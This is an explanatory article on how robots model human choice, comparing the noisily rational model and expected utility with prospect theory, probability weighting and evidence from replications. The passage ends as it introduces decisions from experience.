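# Prospect theory and indifference thresholds as models of human choice in robot learning

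## How robots usually model human choice

A robot that works near people, or for them, needs a model of how people choose. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes an autonomous car waiting to turn left as an oncoming car approaches a light that has just turned yellow. If the oncoming driver brakes, the way is clear. If the driver tries to make the light and the autonomous car has already started its turn, the two collide, so the autonomous car needs to predict what the driver will do. The driver has a 95% chance of getting through before the light turns red. Making the light saves a little time, while failing could mean a ticket or a crash.

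Most robots handle such cases with a model in which the driver wants certain things and, apart from random slips, picks the action that best achieves them. People depart from this model in at least two regular ways. They misweigh risks, gains and losses, which prospect theory corrects for, and they fail to notice very small differences, which Krishnan's threshold of indifference corrects for.

### Expected reward and expected utility

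A reward function gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The driver might put a small positive number on getting home early, a negative one on a ticket and a very large negative one on a crash. When an action can end in several ways, the robot multiplies the reward r of each outcome by its probability p and adds up the results:

R(a) = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

This sum is the expected reward of action a. Kwon and colleagues give an example with money. One option pays $100 for certain, and the other pays $130 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. The expected rewards are $100 and 0.8 × $130 = $104. The gamble's expected reward is slightly higher, but people tend to take the sure $100.

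Expected utility is the same sum with one change. Each amount first goes through a utility function u, which may be curved:

U(a) = p₁u(r₁) + p₂u(r₂) + … + pₖu(rₖ)

Suppose u is the square root, so that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The sure $100 then has a utility of 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × √130, or about 9.1, so a person who maximizes expected utility takes the sure money. The same holds for less sharply curved functions. If utility is the amount won raised to some power, the sure $100 has the higher expected utility for any power below about 0.85.

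So a person can turn down the gamble without making an error. Kwon and colleagues call the sure $100 the suboptimal choice, which is correct if choices are judged by expected reward but may be wrong if they are judged by expected utility. The distinction is easy to miss because robotics researchers sometimes use "expected utility" to mean a sum of plain points, as Kwon and colleagues do in one of their experiments.

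Philosophers treat expected utility as a theory of how people should choose, while classical economics often uses it to describe how they do choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. A robot at an intersection needs a theory of how people do choose. Expected utility is also disputed as a standard of rationality. The encyclopedia's article on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility covers every rational preference.

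### The noisily rational model

Nobody picks the best option every time. People hurry, lose attention or miscalculate. The noisily rational model allows for this by making better options more likely instead of certain. The probability that a person picks action a is

P(a) = exp(κR(a)) / Σ exp(κR(a′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′. The number κ, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly choices follow reward. At κ = 0 every action is equally likely. As κ grows, the probability piles up on the action with the highest expected reward.

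With two options, only the gap between them matters, and the formula shrinks to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(R(a) − R(b))))

Let a person choose between a sure $130 and a sure $100. With κ = 0.01 per dollar, the $30 gap gives κ × 30 = 0.3, and the model predicts that the person takes the $130 about 57% of the time. With κ = 0.1 the product is 3 and the figure rises to about 95%. (The units matter here. Counted in cents, the same person would have a κ one hundred times smaller.)

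Psychologists and economists had this formula long before roboticists did. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the random part to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that people judge options on a scale that varies from one occasion to the next and then choose whichever scores highest. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when further options become available. The axiom implies that each option's probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the scores are exponentials of reward, this is the noisily rational model.

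McFadden connected the two approaches. Suppose a person always chooses the option with the highest R(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random amount drawn separately for each option. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. κ is then inversely proportional to the spread of the random amounts. Chatbot developers also rely on this result. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* to explain how a system can learn a reward function from people's comparisons of two answers.

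The meaning of ε is less settled. A background paper on McFadden from the Nobel Prize (2018) website contrasts a psychological interpretation, in which choice itself is random, with McFadden's, in which each person chooses deterministically and the randomness reflects what the analyst doesn't know about the person or the options. The mathematics is the same under both, and a roboticist who fits κ to data usually can't tell whether a person chose carelessly or considered something the robot's sensors missed.

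The model has predicted well in some settings. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls using it to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before the trains ran. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

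When people choose among more than two options, Luce's axiom also has a well-known problem with near-duplicates. If people are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony, and are then offered a second bicycle in another colour, one would expect half of them to still choose the pony and the other half to divide between the bicycles. The formula instead gives each option a probability of one third. Similarly, when a robot's list of possible human actions contains near-duplicates, such as two almost identical paths around a table, the duplicates draw probability away from all the other actions.

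### Why noise cannot reverse a prediction

A more basic limit remains even with two options. Let a have the higher expected reward and b the lower, and write G for the gap R(a) − R(b), which is above zero. The model gives

P(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(κG))

If κ is zero or more, then so is κG, and exp(κG) is at least 1. The denominator is therefore at least 2, and P(b) is at most one half. The same limit holds with more than two options, because P(b) is still P(a) × exp(−κG), which cannot exceed P(a). Since P(a) and P(b) add up to at most 1, P(b) cannot exceed one half.

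In the earlier choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, the gamble is worth $4 more on average. The model predicts that 40% of people take the sure money at κ = 0.1, 49% at κ = 0.01, and 50%, its maximum, at κ = 0. If 70 out of 100 people take the sure $100, the best-fitting κ is zero, and more data would not improve the fit. Using the same κ for other choices causes further errors, because at κ = 0 the model also predicts that only half of people would choose a sure $130 over a sure $100. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the closest the model can come to describing people who prefer the sure $100 is to give every action the same probability.

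A negative κ would break the limit, but it would also mean that the person prefers the worse option in every choice, including a sure $100 over a sure $130.

The limit applies to whatever number goes into the formula. If the square roots of the dollar amounts are used instead and κ = 1, the model predicts that about 71% of people take the sure $100 over the gamble and about 80% take a sure $130 over a sure $100, so one κ now handles both questions. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can therefore list the same property as an advantage. In its model of choice under risk, the option a person prefers by their own measure of risk gets more than half the probability, and its share grows as the gap in that measure widens. That is reasonable when the robot has the person's own evaluation, but it becomes a problem when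 the robot uses points or dollars and the person is weighing something else.

If braking has the higher expected reward at the intersection, a noisily rational model can therefore never predict that the driver will probably run the light, however many drivers do. More noise lowers the predicted probability of braking, but never below 50%. A very cautious car might wait at even odds anyway, but it would then also wait for all the drivers who were going to stop.

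### Predicting people and learning what they want

Robots use choice models for two purposes. One is predicting what a person will do next, as at the yellow light. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applies the noisily rational model to people on foot. In its running example, a shopper is heading for one of several items in a grocery store, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot begins with equal belief in every pairing of an item with a κ of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. After each step, it multiplies its belief in each pairing by the probability of that step under that pairing, then rescales the beliefs to add up to 1.

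If the shopper's path fits none of the goals, the robot's belief shifts towards low values of κ and its forecast spreads over more of the floor. Lu and colleagues note that κ can be read as confidence in the model of the person as well as a trait of the person. This approach works well for keeping out of someone's way, since a less precise forecast mostly means that the robot leaves some extra room.

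The other purpose is reward inference, which means working out a person's reward function from their choices. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard setup. Each robot behaviour ξ has a list of features Φ(ξ), such as speed or distance from other cars, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ). The robot can measure the features but has to learn the weights ω, which represent how much this particular person cares about each feature.

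To learn them, the robot can put a preference query Q to the person: it shows two or more behaviours and asks which is best. It holds a belief b(ω), a probability for each possible set of weights, and after the answer q it updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(ω) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) × b(ω)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. The choice model supplies the term P(q | Q, ω), the probability that someone with weights ω would give this answer. In the noisily rational model, it is exp(κω·Φ(q)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the behaviours in the query. Bıyık and colleagues assume that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights, so the robot can repeat the update after each answer.

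Suppose merge A saves 3 minutes and leaves 1 car length of clearance, while merge B saves 1 minute and leaves 2 car lengths. The robot considers two kinds of passenger equally likely: a hurried one who cares only about minutes, with ω = (1, 0), and a cautious one who cares only about clearance, with ω = (0, 1). The passenger picks B. With κ = 1, a hurried passenger would pick B about 12% of the time and a cautious one about 73% of the time, so the robot's belief that the passenger is cautious rises from 50% to 86%. How much the robot learns from each answer depends on κ, and with κ = 0.1 the same choice raises that belief only to 54%.

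Even many answers don't fully determine the reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes recovering a reward from expert behaviour as inherently ill-posed, since infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. This is partly because adding the same constant to every reward, or doubling ω while halving κ, leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged.

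A wrong choice model probably does more lasting harm here than in prediction. A robot that wrongly predicts what a driver will do can see the error within seconds, but a bad estimate of ω persists and affects what the robot does in situations nobody asked the person about. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) describes how this can happen when a learner assumes expected utility but the person is sensitive to risk in some other way, because the learned reward then mixes up what the person values with how they weigh uncertainty. If someone treats a 1% chance of a collision as if it were 5%, such a learner will infer that they mind collisions five times as much as they really do.

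### Noise, misweighed risk and unnoticed differences

The noisily rational model was built to account for random departures from rational choice. For example, a driver who would normally brake might get distracted one evening and fail to brake. Because such mistakes are random, people still choose the better option more often over many choices.

People misweigh risk in systematic ways. If drivers regularly treat a 5% chance of a red light as larger than it is, their errors all point the same way, and averaging over more drivers only makes the pattern clearer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard way of training language models on human preferences for this reason, since a fixed κ treats every deviation as uniform noise. They instead lower κ for answers that another language model judges likely to be biased.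 This helps if enough unbiased answers remain for the system to learn from. But κ stays positive, so a biased answer still pushes the estimate in the same direction, with less force. To correct for the bias, the robot would need a model of how the bias affects people's choices.

Failure to notice small differences is a separate problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that asks its passenger whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but the passenger can't tell the options apart. The noisily rational model approximates this by giving nearly equal options nearly even odds. But as long as κ is above zero, the probability of choosing the better option exceeds one half by roughly κ/4 times the gap in reward, and this difference would show up if enough passengers were asked. If people have a real threshold, there is no such difference below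 it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes both possibilities, one in which limited discernment makes choices noisier and one in which a person may declare two options incomparable when their utilities are too close.

A robot can seldom tell from a single answer which departure produced it. A passenger who picks the slower of two merges may have pressed the wrong button, overrated a small chance of a crash, or seen no difference and guessed. To find out, the robot has to vary the questions. For instance, it could widen the gap between the speeds, which should stop the passenger from guessing, or remove the risk of a crash from both options, which should stop the overrating.

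## What prospect theory says

A curved utility function can explain why someone takes a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130, but no curve can explain a pair of answers from 95 respondents that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky report in *Prospect Theory* (1979). The first question offered a choice between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, roughly a typical family's monthly income at the time, and an 80% chance of 4,000. The money was hypothetical. Most respondents (80%) took the sure 3,000. The second question offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

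To see the conflict with expected utility, set the utility of winning nothing at zero, which changes no choice. The two majority choices then require:

- first question: u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > 0.8
- second question: 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.20 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < 0.8

The same ratio would have to lie both above and below 0.8. It is 0.87 under a square-root utility, which fits only the first answer, and 0.75 if utility equals the amount of money, which fits only the second. Differences between people can't fully explain the conflict, because the shares of 80% and 65% add up to 145%, so at least 45% of the respondents must have made both choices.

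The second question is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Economists call the resulting switch the common-ratio effect. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives a more extreme case. A person may prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, but prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. Most people care a great deal about losing certainty but see little difference between one chance in a million and two.

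Prospect theory makes two changes to expected utility. It counts outcomes as gains and losses from some starting level, whereas expected utility is usually applied to a person's total wealth. It also multiplies each outcome's value by a decision weight instead of its probability. The 1979 paper described the shapes of the curves. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave formulas for the curves, estimated the parameters and changed how the weights work. Their revision is called cumulative prospect theory.

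### Gains, losses and the reference point

The reference point is the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. It is often whatever the person has now, but the wording of a question can change it. In another pair of problems, Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine that they had just received 1,000 pounds and could either take another 500 or accept a 50% chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 pounds and then chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Of these, 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between the same final totals, 1,500 pounds for certain or even odds of 1,000 and 2,000.

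The theory therefore has two stages. The person first frames the problem, which includes settling on a reference point, and then evaluates the framed options. Tversky and Kahneman give formulas only for the second stage and acknowledge that no formal theory of framing exists, so anyone who applies the formulas has to supply the reference point from elsewhere. Arriving home at ten past six might be a loss for a driver who expected to be there by six, but a gain for one who expected heavy traffic.

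Once the reference point is fixed, the value function turns each gain or loss x into a felt value:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

Tversky and Kahneman allowed a separate exponent for losses, but the median estimate of α was 0.88 for both gains and losses. An exponent below 1 means that each additional dollar matters less the farther the outcome already is from the reference point. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of $200 a value of 105.9, so the second $100 adds only 48.4.

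λ measures loss aversion. Its median was 2.25, so losing $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. The curve has a kink at zero and falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. It also flattens as losses grow, so losing a second $100 lowers the value by a further 108.8, less than the first. A person who already faces a loss therefore sacrifices relatively little value by risking a larger one.

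The clearest evidence for loss aversion in the 1992 experiment came from coin tosses. For a given loss, participants named the smallest gain that would make the toss acceptable. The median answers were $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150. An ordinary utility curve over total wealth can't plausibly bend sharply enough to explain these answers, because winning or losing $50 barely changes a graduate student's total wealth.

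### Probability weighting

The second curve, w(p), turns a stated probability into a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. For smaller γ, the weight exceeds low probabilities and falls below moderate and high ones. Impossible outcomes still have a weight of 0 and certain ones a weight of 1. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains, while losses have a separate exponent, γ⁻, with a median of 0.69.

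A weight is different from a belief, because someone may know that a chance is 5% and still let it count for more than 5% when choosing. The table below applies the formula at several probabilities, and its last column shows an alternative curve from Prelec.

| Stated probability | Weight for gains (γ = 0.61) | Weight for losses (γ⁻ = 0.69) | Prelec's curve (exponent 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
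| 5% | 0.132 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
| 25% | 0.291 | 0.294 | 0.290 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 | 0.455 |
| 75% | 0.568 | 0.626 | 0.641 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 | 0.793 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 | 0.951 |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape with the same principle they use for the value function. People notice changes most near a boundary, and probability has two boundaries, impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 10% adds 0.186 to its weight and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.288, but raising it from 30% to 40% adds only about 0.05. In *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, Tversky and Wakker (1995) similarly say of the low end that an event has a greater impact when it makes something possible that was impossible before.

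People also behave this way when nobody states any probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on how much the Dow Jones index would change by the next day. The first choice was between a certain $25,000 and a bet that paid $75,000 if the index rose more than 35 points, nothing if it rose between 30 and 35, and $25,000 if it rose less than 30. 68% took the certain $25,000. For the second choice, the experimenters removed the $25,000 for a rise of less than 30 points from both options. Under expected utility, removing the same payoff from both options should not change which one a person prefers. But the first option was no longer certain, and 77% now preferred the chance of $75,000. 53% of the managers switched from the first option to the second.

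### Prelec's curve

Prelec proposed a different formula for the weights:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η), with η between 0 and 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a smaller η bends the curve more. The curve crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, about 37%, for any η. The 1992 curves cross it nearby, at 34% for gains and 38% for losses.

Prelec derived this formula from a condition on choices, whereas the 1992 formula was a convenient fit to data. Suppose a person is indifferent between a sure $10,000 and a coin toss for $30,000, and also between a coin toss for $10,000 and a one-in-six chance of $30,000. Now suppose every prize requires two wins in a row, which squares all the probabilities, and the $10,000 changes to an amount that makes the person indifferent again in the first comparison. Prelec's condition requires the person to be indifferent in the second comparison too, with the same new amount,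 and likewise for three or any other number of wins in a row. Together with the common-ratio effect and some more technical assumptions, this condition allows only curves of his form.

The two curves give similar weights for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but they diverge for very rare events. At one chance in a million, Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.65 gives a weight of about 0.004, more than fifty times the roughly 0.00007 given by the 1992 curve for losses. Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula only for the range from 5% to 95%, and they observe that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. The probability of a serious traffic accident is usually far below 5%, so the choice of formula may matter more there than the exact value of its exponent.

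### Why the weights have to be cumulative

The 1979 version weighted each outcome's probability separately. This could make a plainly worse gamble look better. Compare a 20% chance of $100 with a gamble that pays $100 with a probability of 10%, $99 with a probability of another 10%, and otherwise nothing. The second gamble can never do better than the first and sometimes does a dollar worse. Yet weighting each outcome separately, with the 1992 parameters for gains, gives:

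- 20% chance of $100: 0.261 × 57.5 = 15.0
- 10% chance of $100 and 10% chance of $99: 0.186 × 57.5 + 0.186 × 57.0 = 21.3

Two 10% chances together have a weight of 0.372, while a single 20% chance has a weight of 0.261. Replacing a 20% chance of one prize with 10% chances of two slightly different prizes therefore raises the gamble's value, even if one of the new prizes is smaller than the original. Kahneman and Tversky avoided the problem by assuming that people spot and discard such gambles before evaluating any, and they limited their formula to gambles with at most two nonzero outcomes.

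The cumulative version instead applies the curve to the probability of doing at least this well. The economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler had each found this solution during the 1980s, and Tversky and Kahneman applied it separately to gains and losses. For a gain x, the decision weight is

w(probability of x or better) − w(probability of better than x)

In the example, the $100 outcome keeps its weight of 0.186. The $99 outcome gets w(20%) − w(10%) ≈ 0.261 − 0.186, which is 0.074 when calculated from the unrounded weights. The value of the split gamble falls to 14.97, just below the simple gamble's 15.01, as it should.

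Now take a gamble with three prizes: $150 with a probability of 10%, $100 with 40% and $50 with 50%. Starting from the best prize, the weights are:

- $150: w(10%) = 0.19
- $100: w(50%) − w(10%) = 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23
- $50: 1 − w(50%) = 0.58

The weights add up to 1. The best and worst prizes get more weight than their probabilities, and the middle one gets much less. The distortions nearly cancel out here, so the gamble is worth about as much as a sure $79, just under its expected reward of $80.

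For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and uses the probability of doing at least this badly. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die roll in which the player receives the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. Each outcome has a probability of one sixth, or 0.17. With their median parameters, the gains of $6, $4 and $2 have weights of 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, and the losses of $5, $3 and $1 have weights of 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10. The weights add up to 0.87 rather than 1, which can happen when a gamble mixes gains and losses. On average the game pays the player 50 cents, but its value under the theory is about −1.4, so the theory predicts that people will decline to play.

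Loss aversion accounts for most of this result, but the median parameters may overstate how loss-averse people are. They imply that a person would need a possible gain of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, while the median participant asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters to each participant and then took the median of each parameter separately, so the medians together may not describe any actual person's choices.

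People sometimes choose a plainly worse gamble when its presentation hides the comparison. The cumulative version cannot account for this, although the 1979 version could, as Tversky and Kahneman concede.

### The sure thing and the gamble

The choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130 now comes out the way most people choose. Both options are gains, and the curve gives 80% a weight of 0.607:

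- sure $100: 100^0.88 = 57.5
- 80% chance of $130: 0.607 × 130^0.88 = 0.607 × 72.5 = 44.0

The sure money has the higher value because of the probability weighting, even though the gamble's expected reward is $4 higher. If the person weighted the 80% correctly and only the value function were curved, the gamble would be worth 0.8 × 72.5 = 58.0, slightly more than the sure money.

The same parameters also reproduce the pair of choices that expected utility could not:

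| Option | Decision weight | Value of prize | Value of option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 4,000 at 80% | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 3,000 at 25% | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 4,000 at 20% | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 |

The value of 3,000 is about 0.78 times that of 4,000, so prospect theory predicts that people choose the 4,000 option only if its weight is more than about 0.78 times the weight of the 3,000 option. In both questions the chance of winning 4,000 is 0.8 times the chance of winning 3,000, which is why expected utility treats the questions alike. The ratio of the weights, however, differs between them. In the first question it is 0.61, so the theory predicts the sure 3,000. In the second it is 0.261/0.291, or 0.90, so the theory predicts the 4,000 option. Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.65 gives ratios of 0.69 and 0.88 and so predicts the same two choices.

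### The fourfold pattern

For simple gambles with a single gain or a single loss, prospect theory predicts that people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, over three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven then covered the range where the student's preference had switched. The midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected served as the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure sum that the student considered equally good. For a gain or loss of $100, the median cash equivalents were:

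| Chance of the outcome | Gain of $100 | Loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 (expected reward $5): risk seeking | −$8 (expected reward −$5): risk averse |
| 95% | $78 (expected reward $95): risk averse | −$84 (expected reward −$95): risk seeking |

The median student preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $10, and would pay up to $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. Such preferences help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In the lower right cell, students would pay at most $84 to avoid a gamble that loses $95 on average. With the median parameters, the formulas give $10, −$8, $77 and −$83 for the four cells. They fit well except for the unlikely gain, which students valued even more than the formulas predict.

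People's preference in the original 3,000/4,000 question also reversed when the likely outcome was a loss. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble, although it loses 200 more on average.

Probability weighting produces most of the pattern. It inflates small probabilities, which makes a long-shot prize more attractive and a rare loss more frightening, and it shrinks large ones. The value function strengthens this effect for likely outcomes but weakens it for unlikely ones. It flattens out for gains, which makes a large prize less tempting, so people prefer a lottery ticket to its expected reward only when overweighting more than offsets the flattening. Prelec shows that, with his weighting curve and a power function for value, this always happens at small enough probabilities, and the exponent of the value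 function only changes how wide that range of probabilities is.

The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. Students who were more cautious than others about gains tended to be slightly bolder about losses of similar probability, and how a student treated unlikely gains was almost unrelated to how they treated likely losses. The pattern therefore didn't reflect a general taste for risk that varied from person to person, and a robot that gives each person a single number for risk aversion would miss it.

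### From values to choice probabilities

The theory as described so far predicts that a person always takes the option with the higher value, but real people are less consistent. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, reviews eight experiments that asked people the same question more than once, and finds that they typically changed their answer 10% to 30% of the time. In one of the oldest, from 1951, a participant could decline a bet or accept a one-in-three chance of winning a few cents at the risk of losing 5 cents. He always declined when the prize was 7 cents, always accepted when it was 16, and sometimes accepted when it was in between.

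The usual remedy is to use the noisily rational model with V(a), the prospect-theory value of option a, in place of its expected reward:

P(a) = exp(κV(a)) / Σ exp(κV(a′))

Under prospect theory, people can be more likely to choose the option with the lower expected reward. With κ = 0.1 and a gap of 13.5 between the sure $100 and the 80% chance of $130, the prospect theory model predicts that 79% of people take the sure money, compared with 40% under the model based on expected reward. It also predicts that 82% of people prefer a sure $130 to a sure $100, so it can explain people's caution without assuming they are careless.

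For the 3,000/4,000 pair, the model correctly predicts which option most people chose in each question, but only roughly predicts the size of each majority. With κ set to 0.0056 to match the 80% who took the sure 3,000, it predicts that 57% will choose the 4,000 in the second question, and 65% did.

κ had to shrink so much between these examples because the model depends on the difference between two values, and differences grow with the stakes. With κ still at 0.1, multiplying the dollar amounts by ten would raise the predicted share taking the sure money from 79% to almost 100%. One alternative makes the probabilities depend on the ratio of the two values instead, which stays the same when all the amounts grow in proportion. Stott found that this rule, which goes back to Luce, fitted people's choices slightly better on average than the exponential one.

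Stott's main question was which formulas work best together. He fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting curve and choice rule to the answers of 96 people, each of whom made 90 choices between gambles. The best combination was a power value function, Prelec's curve and the exponential rule, though six others did about as well. His parameter estimates were far from those of 1992. The median exponent of the power value function was only 0.19, and a weighting curve of another form was almost straight. He suggests that the large nominal stakes, up to £40,000, and the way he paid participants may have contributed to the difference.

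Different parameters can also have similar effects on choices. A person who takes few risks might have a sharply curved value function or give likely gains a low weight, and choices between gambles often fit both explanations about equally well. Telling them apart requires questions in which prizes and probabilities vary independently.

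## How well prospect theory describes people

Kahneman and Tversky built the 1979 theory on hypothetical choices by students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. No question had more than 141 respondents. A robot that uses the theory will deal with a much wider range of people, and many of them will learn about risks by watching the robot instead of reading probabilities.

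### The original choices, forty years later

In 2019, Ruggeri et al. put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, and they published the results in 2020 as *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*. They rescaled the amounts so that 3,000 Israeli pounds became roughly a typical monthly household income in each country, or about $6,000 in the United States. Everyone answered all 17 questions online in random order, and the money was again hypothetical.

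Sixteen of these questions had produced a clear majority in 1979. With all the countries pooled, 15 of them produced a majority for the same answer. Prospect theory depends more on how answers change from one question to another, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions replicated. Across countries and questions, however, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

The question that failed is the second one in the 3,000/4,000 pair, where the share choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 fell from 65% to 51%, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Most people still took the sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, so choices still shifted towards the larger prize when both probabilities fell. But random noise could now explain part of this shift. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. The noisily rational model with a curved utility function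 therefore predicts that if 80% of people chose the sure 3,000 in the first question, 59% would choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second.

Noise cannot explain people's answers to another pair of questions. In the first, people chose between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000. In the second, the prizes were the same but the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%. The smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both questions, so expected utility theory ranks the options the same way in both. Yet most people preferred the smaller prize in the first question and the larger prize in the second, and this reversal replicated in all 19 countries.

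The weakest results came from turning gains into losses, which prospect theory predicts will reverse people's preferences. For example, people who prefer a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5 should prefer a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. This reversal replicated in only 63% of the countries. Serious robot accidents are also rare, large losses, so the theory may describe choices about them less reliably than its overall record suggests.

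Ruggeri et al. also examined each person's answers to pairs of questions. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs, but it would account for 75% even if people answered at random, because only one of the four possible combinations of answers to each pair contradicts it. A better indication is that 47% of the pairs fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, while 9% fitted neither.

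The most common number of pairs per person that only prospect theory could explain was five out of 13. An earlier replication in a single country, with mostly less numerate participants, found two out of nine. So not every member of a group follows its typical pattern, and a robot that predicts one driver's choices from the average driver's will often be wrong. The robot also can't use age or gender to guess how the driver differs from the average, because no demographic variable consistently predicted people's choices.

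### How much losses weigh

The replication leaves loss aversion largely untested. None of the 17 questions offered a gamble in which the person could either win or lose. Without such gambles, λ has little effect on which option the theory predicts, because it multiplies the value of every loss equally. Ruggeri et al. acknowledge that their results cannot separate loss aversion from rival explanations such as a preference for the status quo.

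That rival explanation is central to a dispute that the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker intensified in 2018. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, they argued that the evidence does not show that losses generally have more impact than gains. Many of the classic experiments do not separate avoiding a loss from leaving things as they are. In the 1992 coin tosses, too, a participant who turned down a toss avoided a possible loss but also kept what they had, so someone who simply disliked change might have demanded the same high prize. Gal and Rucker argued that whether losses weigh more than gains depends on the context.

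Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with data from 17,720 people in five samples. People who knew more about a subject or had more experience with it were less loss-averse about it, but on average even they gave losses more weight than gains. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer found a mean λ of about 1.96 across 607 estimates from 150 articles. On this evidence, loss aversion is common, but its strength varies with the person and the setting, which means much of Gal and Rucker's criticism still holds.

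The size of λ makes a large practical difference. Suppose someone faces an even chance of losing $100, and the other 1992 parameters hold. The gain they would need in order to accept is:

| Loss aversion (λ) | Smallest acceptable gain |
|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | $109 |
| 1.5 | $173 |
| 2.25 (the 1992 median) | $274 |

A robot can also create the confusion that Gal and Rucker describe. If it asks a passenger whether to leave the planned route for a faster but less certain one, a passenger who refuses could fear a delay or just not want to change plans. Offering both routes as new options would remove the second explanation.

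The other parameters also vary between studies, as Stott's much lower estimate of α shows. With the 1992 parameters, a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth about $37. With Stott's α of 0.19 and no probability weighting, it is worth about $2.60, and hardly anyone would trade it for so little. It would therefore be a mistake to copy published parameters into a robot without checking them on the task at hand.

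### When people learn the risks by experience

Almost all the choices so far came with stated probabilities. A person who works with a robot arm usually isn't told how reliable it is and has to judge from the times it has worked or failed. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether people choose differently when they learn probabilities from experience.

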